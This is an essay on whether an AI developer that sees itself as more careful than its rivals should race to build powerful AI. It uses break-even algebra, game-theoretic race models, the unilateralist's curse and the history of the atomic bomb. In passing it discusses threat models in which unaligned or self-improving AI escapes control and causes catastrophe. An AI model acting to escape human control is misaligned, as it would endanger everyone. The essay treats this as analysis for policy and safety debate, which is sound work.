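# Whether the most virtuous AI developer should race: duties to stakeholders and humanity when no one knows who will benefit

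## The argument that the better developer should build first

The better-developer argument is that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) with better values or more care than its rivals may, or even must, try to build powerful AI before they do. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models (the frontier developers), signed the Statement on AI Risk, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies kept building. The usual explanation for this apparent contradiction is that others would build the technology anyway, and would do it worse.

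Supporters and critics describe the argument in much the same way. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), Van Belle remarks in passing that well-funded groups with dubious aims are already at work, so people with kinder intentions should not hold back too much. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects the argument in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the essayist Scott Alexander, whose acronym SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Buterin summarizes it, powerful AI is dangerous, so the good side should hurry and then use the time it has gained before the bad side catches up.

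"Powerful AI" can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than people in almost every field. Both raise the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes alignment as the technical challenge of keeping a system's objectives compatible with human welfare as its abilities grow. A superintelligence with incompatible objectives could end human control or human life. Alignment does not remove every danger, because a superintelligence that obeys its owner gives that owner power that nobody else can check.

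Racing means developing faster than one otherwise would, and with less care, to be ahead of rivals. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat a willingness to give up some safety for a competitive advantage as part of what racing means. Safety suffers because, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI is quicker and easier to develop without regard for it. A race therefore leaves less time and money for alignment work. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

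A careful developer wants a lead over its nearest rival so that it has time for safety work. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends a fallback plan in case governments cannot agree on a global pause. The careful companies at the front would stop for as long as their joint lead lasts, use AI on the brink of superintelligence to study alignment, and release the result just before careless rivals overtake them. His examples are leads of two and six months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month.

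### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Someone will build powerful AI soon, whoever abstains.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it.
3. This developer would do better than its rivals.
4. By entering the race, or by speeding up, this developer becomes likelier to win.
5. The gain from that exceeds the danger that its entry or extra speed adds.

The claim that someone will build it anyway leaves out the safest outcome, in which nobody does. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment from November 2026, quotes Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic, who holds that no vision of the future is inevitable, however much money is behind it. Each developer can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would not stop the others, but the others keep going partly because of that developer, so the claim can still be false of the developers as a group. In *A Letter to My Former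 Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh, who left Anthropic that summer, believes that the company put pressure on OpenAI and Google to keep going.

It is easier to accept that the outcome depends on who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If a government forced every developer to take the same precautions, the outcome would depend less on which developer won.

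Anthropic's own version of the argument is more guarded than the five premises. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* quotes a June 2026 post in which the company said that slowing down would be good but might leave everyone less safe if the least cautious caught up. In a passage reproduced in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei denies that the company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

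### Permission and duty

If all five premises hold, the world is safer if the developer enters than if it stays out, but it does not follow that the developer must enter. Ordinary morality lets people decline to do good when it would require a very great sacrifice from them. It also forbids some ways of doing good, including those that expose people to grave danger without their agreement. The premises therefore show at most that the developer may enter, and only if no such prohibition applies.

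To establish a duty, the argument needs the further premise that whoever can reduce a grave danger to everyone must do so by the most effective means open to them, even if this requires great personal sacrifice and endangers others. Someone who believes that the right act is always the one with the best expected results already accepts this. But that person needs a stronger version of the fifth premise, in which entering is better than doing nothing and also better than anything else the same people could do with the same talent and money, such as campaigning for a treaty or doing safety research for the most careful existing developer.

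Alexander argues against a duty to stop building AI, but his argument does not establish a duty to start. In a reply to Buterin, reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says that his first choice is a pause that includes everyone. He compares a careful developer, if that fails, to a good country stuck in a war. He would not demand that Ukraine surrender alone, or that good people desert its army, but this position does not oblige anyone to start an arms company.

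Pace thinks the better developer isn't even permitted to build first. He imagines that drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and that a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that foiled the cartels' plot should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too. In the Ukraine analogy, the better party is defending its own territory, whereas the militia is seizing something that belongs to all Mexicans. If building superintelligence resembles the militia's coup, a developer can be sincere, and better than its rivals, and still have no right to build it.

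### The break-even condition

Simple algebra shows how much the fifth premise demands. Let R be the risk of catastrophe if the rival wins, and M the risk if the developer wins. Let w be the developer's chance of winning once it enters, and let D be the danger that its entry adds to both risks, because everyone then hurries more. If the developer stays out, the rival wins and the total risk is R. If it enters, the total risk is

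w(M + D) + (1 − w)(R + D) = R − w(R − M) + D.

Entry lowers the total only if this sum is smaller than R, which is to say only if

D < w(R − M).

The right-hand side is the developer's safety advantage multiplied by its chance of winning. The world bears the added danger D whoever wins.

If R = 30%, M = 20% and w = 40%, the developer's advantage is 10 percentage points, and 40% of that is 4, so entry lowers the total risk only if the added danger is below 4 points. If entry adds 3 points, the total risk falls from 30% to 29%. But if the developer's true advantage is half of what it believed, M is really 25% and the limit drops to 2 points. The same entry then raises the total risk to 31%. A developer that overestimates its advantage can therefore increase the total risk by entering when it expected to reduce it.

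Developers are likely to overestimate how much better they are than their rivals. Zarkesh argues that a company that justifies its speed by distrust of its competitors has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because a kinder view would make its speed harder to defend. Buterin suspects that in the average conflict both sides have equally good grounds to believe they are right. If so, each of two rivals will judge itself comfortably better than the other, and at least one will be wrong.

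The condition is stricter for a developer already in the race. If going faster would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 50%, only the extra 10 percentage points count, and with the original figures the added danger must stay below 1 point. The condition is also stricter if the developer would mostly be winning in place of a rival nearly as careful as itself. If that rival's risk is 22% instead of 30%, the limit for a new entrant falls from 4 points to 0.8.

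Much also depends on which catastrophe one fears. Someone who worries chiefly about a tyrant in command of an obedient superintelligence can reasonably see a large gap between R and M. The gap is small for someone who thinks nobody knows how to align such a system, because a well-intentioned developer wouldn't know how either. Alexander is optimistic about alignment. In an exchange that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% but gives a really good version of his fallback plan more than a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, his opponent in the exchange, finds it extremely implausible that one side would solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, M is far higher than Alexander supposes, and entering the race is a mistake even if it adds very little danger.

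Even with accurate figures, the condition leaves out who is entitled to take the risk. A developer that enters with the figures above and wins has itself exposed everyone alive to a 23% chance of catastrophe, and they have not consented to that just because the risk would otherwise have been 30%. The condition also leaves out who gains if all goes well, since R and M would be the same whether the developer shared the wealth from superintelligence with the whole world or kept it for shareholders. Finally, it treats M as fixed, but the developer estimates M when it enters and acts on its values years later, when investors, governments and its own success may have changed them.

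### Whether AI is a race at all

People who talk of winning assume that AI development is a race with a prize for coming first. Alexander questioned this in a 2023 essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and every developed country has electricity today. Alexander said the same of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought that AI would usually be like stealth bombers, since a country without them merely had slightly worse planes.

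He argues that very fast growth would do little to change this. If AI made economies double every four years, growing about 20% a year, a country two years ahead would be about 40% richer than its rival. That is a large advantage but not a decisive one, since Russia's economy is ten times the size of Ukraine's and that did not guarantee Russia victory.

Alexander made two exceptions for AI. If unaligned AI could destroy humanity once it passed some level of ability, it would be good for companies that care about alignment to reach that level first, though he added that this was academic in 2023, when nobody knew how to align such systems. The other exception is what he calls a fast takeoff, in which an AI that could improve its own intelligence in a loop might compress millennia of progress into months or days. A lead of six months would then decide everything, but nobody would have time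 to correct the system between one level and the next, so even a well-intentioned winner would probably lose control of it.

Alexander also doubted that the winner's character matters much if alignment succeeds. He argued that resources would be so abundant that any ruler short of a sadist would be willing to let everyone live well, and he thought this was true of Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg. If he is right, the better developer's advantage lies almost entirely in technical care, and virtue adds little. But the argument relies heavily on the decency of a ruler whom nobody can remove, and Alexander conceded that much depends on the ruler not being a sadist.

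Formal work often makes the opposite assumption. Tan's model gives the developer that comes second a payoff of roughly zero. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, replies that the United States could not keep its monopoly over the atomic bomb and that AI has no clear finishing line. How much coming first matters depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its more capable successors. This was speculation in 2023, but by 2026, as Olson reports, an Anthropic engineer was describing days on which AI had automated everything. Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, told her that he still expected bottlenecks that would take years to clear. The exception has become more relevant since Alexander wrote, but no one has shown that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

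Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has a different objection, which holds even if the prize is enormous. She wrote in Time in 2023 that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might drown everybody, but that Bob might sprint anyway, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob. This is the better-developer argument, and Grace thinks even a selfish person might do best to walk slowly. Her reasons closely match the terms of the break-even condition: how much safety a slower pace adds, how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and how the others respond.

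A defender of this argument can answer that rivals are already racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that people are racing but denies that this makes racing a good strategy for them. Cities might race to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, even though the horses may be full of soldiers. If racing served everyone's selfish interest, rivals would be hard to stop, but if they are making a mistake, someone could persuade them of it. In that case, a developer that cites their determination as its reason to hurry has given up on persuasion too early.

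Race models bear on whether the gain exceeds the added danger when every developer thinks itself the safest. The history of the atomic bomb bears on whether a rival really would build anyway, and OpenAI's history bears on whether a developer that begins better stays better. Anthropic's strategy raises the question of whether making a careful developer more likely to win brings more safety than danger. Its stock market listing raises the question of whether a developer that owes duties to investors can still do better than its rivals. Nick Bostrom's calculation for people now alive bears on what counts as a gain and for whom. The rivalry with China bears on how far the outcome depends on who wins, and the dispute of autumn 2026 bears on whether other developers would act differently if one abstained. The older arguments for rule by the better party bear on a further premise, that being better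 can create a duty to act for everyone else.

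## Models of a race in which every developer thinks it is the safest

Whether a careful developer's entry brings more safety than danger depends on how its rivals respond, which game theory is designed to work out. Most later models of AI races start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI and the race ends. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety: the AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

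A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at se/µ = 1/n. This gives

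s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take every precaution and the risk disappears. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because skimping on precautions gains a team little when skill decides the result. When µ is close to zero, teams take no precautions in the only equilibrium.

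Knowing more about teams' capabilities usually raises the risk. For two teams at full enmity with µ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams skimp on safety to make up for their weakness, and the risk is 33%. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the risk is 42%. When enmity and µ are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

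Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public, and also when they are unknown, unless µ is large enough for complete safety. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

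Enmity causes the race in this model, since teams with no enmity (e = 0) choose complete safety no matter how many there are. A well-meaning newcomer is modeled like any other team. It increases the number of teams, n, by one, and if it cares who wins, it cuts its precautions as the others do.

### Firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, yet the firms still race.

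Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The result therefore depends on a firm being unable to protect itself by leaving. It also depends on the firm ignoring how its departure would help everyone else, which a developer that claims to act for humanity is not entitled to do.

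More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources also make AGI safer, because they leave more for precautions, but above that number they make it more dangerous. Whether a safety-minded investor does good by funding another careful laboratory could therefore depend on how many firms are already competing.

In the model, a careful developer can help by convincingly committing to move slowly and spend more on safety. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project built for safety could have a similar effect. Both would help by being reliably slow, whereas the better-developer argument relies on the careful developer arriving first. A promise that lapses whenever a rival catches up would not lead competitors to slow down.

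*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. In its model, every player's system goes into use, and the least restrained system sets the risk of catastrophe for all. A player that is more careful than its least careful rival makes nobody safer and becomes less likely to win, so it relaxes its restrictions until the two match. Every player ends at the same level of restriction, and the player that values victory most determines which levels can last. A single developer would choose a safer level than two would. But if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two rivals are more reckless than many, because a slightly stronger system seldom changes who wins when there are many rivals.

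The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to the losers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a careful team that wins makes the world safe because its win ends the race. In Polborn's model, careless rivals remain in business, so a careful developer's win achieves little unless the winner can also restrain them.

### Benevolent preemption

Tan's model, in which the loser gets almost nothing, concerns the moment of release. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of releasing it, D the cost of a catastrophe and π the probability that the system is safe. A player that releases first expects

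πV − (1 − π)D − I.

A player that waits while its rival releases has an expected payoff of −(1 − π)D, since a catastrophe would harm it too. The same term appears in its expected payoff from releasing first, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Releasing first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose I = 1, π = 80% and D = 20. A player will release once V exceeds 1.25, but the release has a positive expected value for that player only when V exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If D doubles to 40, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 11.25, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Sharing the prize makes the region smaller, and if the loser were guaranteed half the gains, no player would have a reason to release first.

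The two catastrophe terms cancel because of the assumption that the rival will release just as soon, and with just as little safety, even if the other player waits. If one player's restraint led the other to wait even a year for more safety research, the terms would differ and D would matter again.

Tan then supposes that a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. This belief adds D(π_self − π_rival) to the value of going first, an amount Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example above, a player that thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's is 75% safe has a premium of 20 × 0.05 = 1. That covers the cost of release, so the player would go first even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. The premium grows with D, so a player that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to go first.

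Tan calls this behaviour benevolent preemption and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each has justified moving fast on the grounds that his own company is more careful than its rivals, but at most one of the three companies can be the safest. The premium also leaves out the danger added by the developer's own haste, which the break-even condition subtracts.

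Suppose two teams both behave this way in a variation on Armstrong and colleagues' model, with no enmity, µ = 1 and capabilities unknown. Each wants only that the winner be safe, but believes the other has settled for s = 0.5. A team that takes complete precautions then expects a 56% chance of a safe outcome, because its careless rival would usually win. Cutting its own safety to 0.83 would let it win more often and raise that chance to 57%, so both teams cut. If both were wrong about each other, the risk of disaster is 17%, whereas it would have been zero if they had trusted each other.

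A correct suspicion gains a team about one percentage point, but if only one team makes the cut and its rival was in fact fully careful, the cut adds 11 percentage points of risk. A team unsure whether its rival is half careful or fully careful would have to be more than 80% sure that it is half careful before even the slightest cut was worthwhile. The exact figures depend on the simple set-up, but the example shows how good intentions can start a race without greed or hostility on either side.

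### When fear of catastrophe stops a race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that the prospect of a catastrophe can stop a race if it is frightening enough. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing means working more slowly but with complete safety, so a state that pauses can still win.

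A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four outcomes are possible:

- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, each prefers to pause if the other pauses, but to race if the other races.
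- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much the outcome depends on C. Two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty, both race if C is below 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of races in which both behave alike, it pauses whatever its rival does once C passes 1.4, but the follower keeps racing against the paused leader until C passes 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6 the states are therefore in Subversion, where the leader's caution gives a less fearful rival a chance to win.

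These results assume that a catastrophe can be far worse than losing the race and that a pause is perfectly safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than the success of the most hated rival. If superintelligence remained dangerous after a pause, a state would have less reason to pause. Roussel and colleagues estimated the 15% themselves from surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

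A 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar result with less machinery. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by building whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as it can count on the other to do the same. Let q be the chance that the builder loses control. If the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only when

q < W/(W + D),

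where W is now the value of winning and D the harm of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once q passes 10%. The harm of losing to a rival does not appear in the formula, because a side that is deciding whether to break a mutual pause has no racing rival to lose to.

Fear of catastrophe therefore does nothing to slow the race in Tan's model, and it speeds up players who think they are safer than their rivals. In the other two models, it can stop the race. Tan assumes that a rival is already going ahead. In the other models, the question is whether both sides would hold back if each could rely on the other to do so. Algebra cannot establish which description fits a particular year or pair of companies. It also cannot measure enmity or the harm from a catastrophe, or show which real developer is the safest. The models take these as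 given, or use the developers' own beliefs about them, which may be wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that building a certain system would do more harm than good, and that each of five well-meaning developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it should go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, which is 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. In general, if N developers each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that somebody acts on it is

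1 − (1 − p)^N.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this can happen when everyone is altruistic and no individual is biased. The group's average judgement may be excellent, but the most optimistic member decides whether the project goes ahead. In one example, the errors in the agents' estimates of the project's value follow a bell curve, and its true value is one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) below zero. With four agents, there is about an even chance that at least one proceeds.

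The 41% figure assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who read the same papers and hire from one another probably make similar mistakes, and if they always erred together, the figure would be only 10%. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses how the curse also weakens when agents treat others' restraint as evidence against acting. But AI developers mostly see each other building, and a rival's decision to build is no evidence that building is wise if the rival builds only because everyone else does.

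Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a project's value does not depend on who carries it out, which the better-developer argument denies. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies most directly to whoever first decides to build powerful AI. It affects later entrants through their estimates of how much better they are, because the developer that most overestimates its own advantage is the most likely to enter. The curse also works in reverse when a single party can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. If a pause requires every developer to join, the one most sceptical of pausing can prevent it.

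### Inflated moral self-assessment

Random errors are enough to produce the curse, but people's errors about their own morality are mostly overestimates. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (Tappin and McKay, 2016) analysed answers from 270 people recruited online. The participants rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits, ten each for morality, ability and sociability, and also rated how desirable each trait was. On average, they gave themselves 5.9 for honesty and 6.1 for trustworthiness, and gave the average person 4.4 and 4.3.

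Some of this difference is reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so it makes sense to rate strangers nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay estimated this reasonable part by measuring how closely each person's self-ratings resembled everyone else's, which shows how well people can judge others by themselves. The irrational remainder was 1.11 standard deviations for morality, a large effect, compared with 0.79 for ability and almost nothing for sociability. About 90% of the participants irrationally inflated their own morality.

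The study compared ratings with other ratings and did not observe behavior. Its participants were also individuals, whereas companies have boards and critics who might correct a flattering self-image, or colleagues who might reinforce it. It is unclear whether people who feel morally superior behave any better. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews studies in which such feelings were unrelated to trustworthiness, and others in which people who had been made to feel superior then behaved more morally or helpfully. Because nine people in ten inflate their moral superiority, a developer's sincere conviction that it is the most responsible is weak evidence that it is, even to itself.

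### How a safer developer should discount its own judgement

Even a developer that really is the safest has to allow for the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. A sensible bidder asks what the item is worth if everyone else has valued it lower, and bids less. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the same correction. In their example, the project's possible values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. With two agents, each should act only if it estimates the project's value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

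The correction can be large enough to reverse a decision to enter. Suppose five developers considering entry are all equally safer than the present leader, and each estimates that advantage with a typical error of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of five unbiased estimates is too high by 1.16 times the typical error, or about 6 points. A developer that believes it is 10 points safer, and learns that its estimate is the highest of the five, should therefore expect an advantage of about 4 points. If it has a 40% chance of winning, its entry does net harm once it adds more than 1.6 points of danger, compared with 4 points before the correction. If the developer also overrates its own morality, as is usual, the true limit is even lower.

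A developer should trust evidence that outsiders can check more than its own sense of integrity. It could ask critics to compare its precautions with its rivals' without telling them which developer took which precautions, or check how often it kept past safety commitments when they became expensive. If its advantage appears only in its own assessment, it should assume that its rivals rate themselves just as favourably.

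Bostrom and colleagues also suggest leaving the decision to the group, through existing law or a majority vote. A developer can follow the group's decision while still believing that its own view is right, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought". They note that if only those able to carry out a project vote, the vote excludes people who thought it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among frontier developers would leave out researchers who refused to found such companies, along with almost everyone who would bear the risk. Bostrom and colleagues mention a wider vote among all those affected but do not choose between the options.

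Deferring to the group can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without general consent have more often done good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies were often so deferential that a little recklessness helped correct for it. Their case for restraint is strongest where people are not already too deferential, and companies that compete for investment and prestige by being first are unlikely to be.

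## The atomic bomb: a race against a worse rival, and what happened when the rival dropped out

In the Manhattan Project, the United States built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. Many of the project's scientists had fled Nazi rule and joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Few winners could have been worse, so the gap between R and M in the break-even condition was very large. But the condition also assumes that the rival will build the weapon if the developer stays out. Germany did not build it, and the Allies had good evidence of this well before they had their own bomb.

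### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes a bomb possible, in December 1938. By April 1939, the German government had started a uranium research programme and banned uranium exports, according to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, took his worries to Albert Einstein, and together they prepared a warning to President Roosevelt.

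Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, wrote that a nuclear chain reaction now seemed almost certain. He thought a bomb was conceivable but much less certain, and that it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. His evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. But Einstein asked only for an official contact for the physicists, a supply of ore and money for university laboratories. Given what was known in 1939, this request was reasonable because it cost little and research was the only way to find out whether a bomb would work.

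The United States decided to build the bomb in 1942, when its fear of a German bomb was at its height. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists were as capable and determined as his own. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort to be a priority, and that nobody else was likely to build one either.

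By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. That standard is almost impossible to meet, because failing to find a bomb project doesn't prove that none exists. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

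Allied investigators reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Their chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later said that documents there showed beyond doubt that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research (quoted in Quinn). The original reason for the American project was gone, but work continued, with the first test still eight months away. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* reports that Einstein said afterwards he would never have lifted a finger had he known that Germany would fail.

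### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, as part of the British team. He left in December 1944 and first explained why in public four decades later. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes his reason for starting work on the bomb. Rotblat had convinced himself that only an Allied bomb, and the threat of retaliation, could stop Germany from using one, and he never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany.

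In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for another nine months. He asked to leave once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb.

Rotblat later asked other scientists why they had not done the same. The most common answer was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought debate about the bomb's use could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most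 scientists were content to let others decide. There was little or nothing left to decide by the time those waiting for the test or for peace were ready to object.

Rotblat's departure could not change his colleagues' minds, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he let them believe he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. Recent resignations from AI companies have at least been public.

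Rotblat's own account of why he left may also be too simple. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British partly pushed him out. Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality, and James Chadwick, who led the British team, wanted to remove its non-British members to calm a dispute with the Americans. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, still calls the departure noble but says it was far more complicated than Rotblat made it sound. If Brown is right, Rotblat is not a clear example of a builder who stopped when the reason for building lapsed, even though he is the best-known one. Rotblat could not promise that he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

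### Scientists who asked for restraint

Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that on 1 June a government panel, the Interim Committee, decided in favour of using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory sent the government their objections.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, the attack would destroy the trust that an agreement needed, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If they could not, an arms race would begin the morning after the weapon was revealed, so the United States would do better to delay revealing it while extending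 its lead. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union took four.

They also answered two arguments for using the bomb simply because it existed. They said scientists had started work on it because they feared Germany would get one, so it was not odd for them to hesitate to use it now. They also said the money already spent did not require a return. The United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas, and the public would understand that a country may prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency.

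In July, 70 people at the same laboratory signed Szilard's (1945) *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight, but asked President Truman not to permit them unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused. They wrote that America's lead "brings with it the obligation of restraint," because they thought their country's example would shape what others did. The better-developer argument, by contrast, treats a lead as something that a responsible party should pursue and use.

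Truman never saw the petition. While Szilard was still collecting signatures, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about a 1943 conversation with Szilard. According to *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed anything secret.

There was a serious argument for using the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought that only its use on Japan would make the public understand the danger well enough to avoid a nuclear war later, according to *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), an opinionated essay by Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which fits this view, although a demonstration might have had the same effect. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end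 of that year. The scientists had disagreed about whether to drop them, but they did not make the decision.

### The monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The nuclear race continued after the Allies defeated Germany. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that the balance of power was gone and demanded a bomb as quickly as possible. One of them, Igor Golovin, recalled that their only thought was to finish before an American bomb fell on them (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). Fear of a rival's bomb had also been the Allied scientists' reason for building one in 1942.

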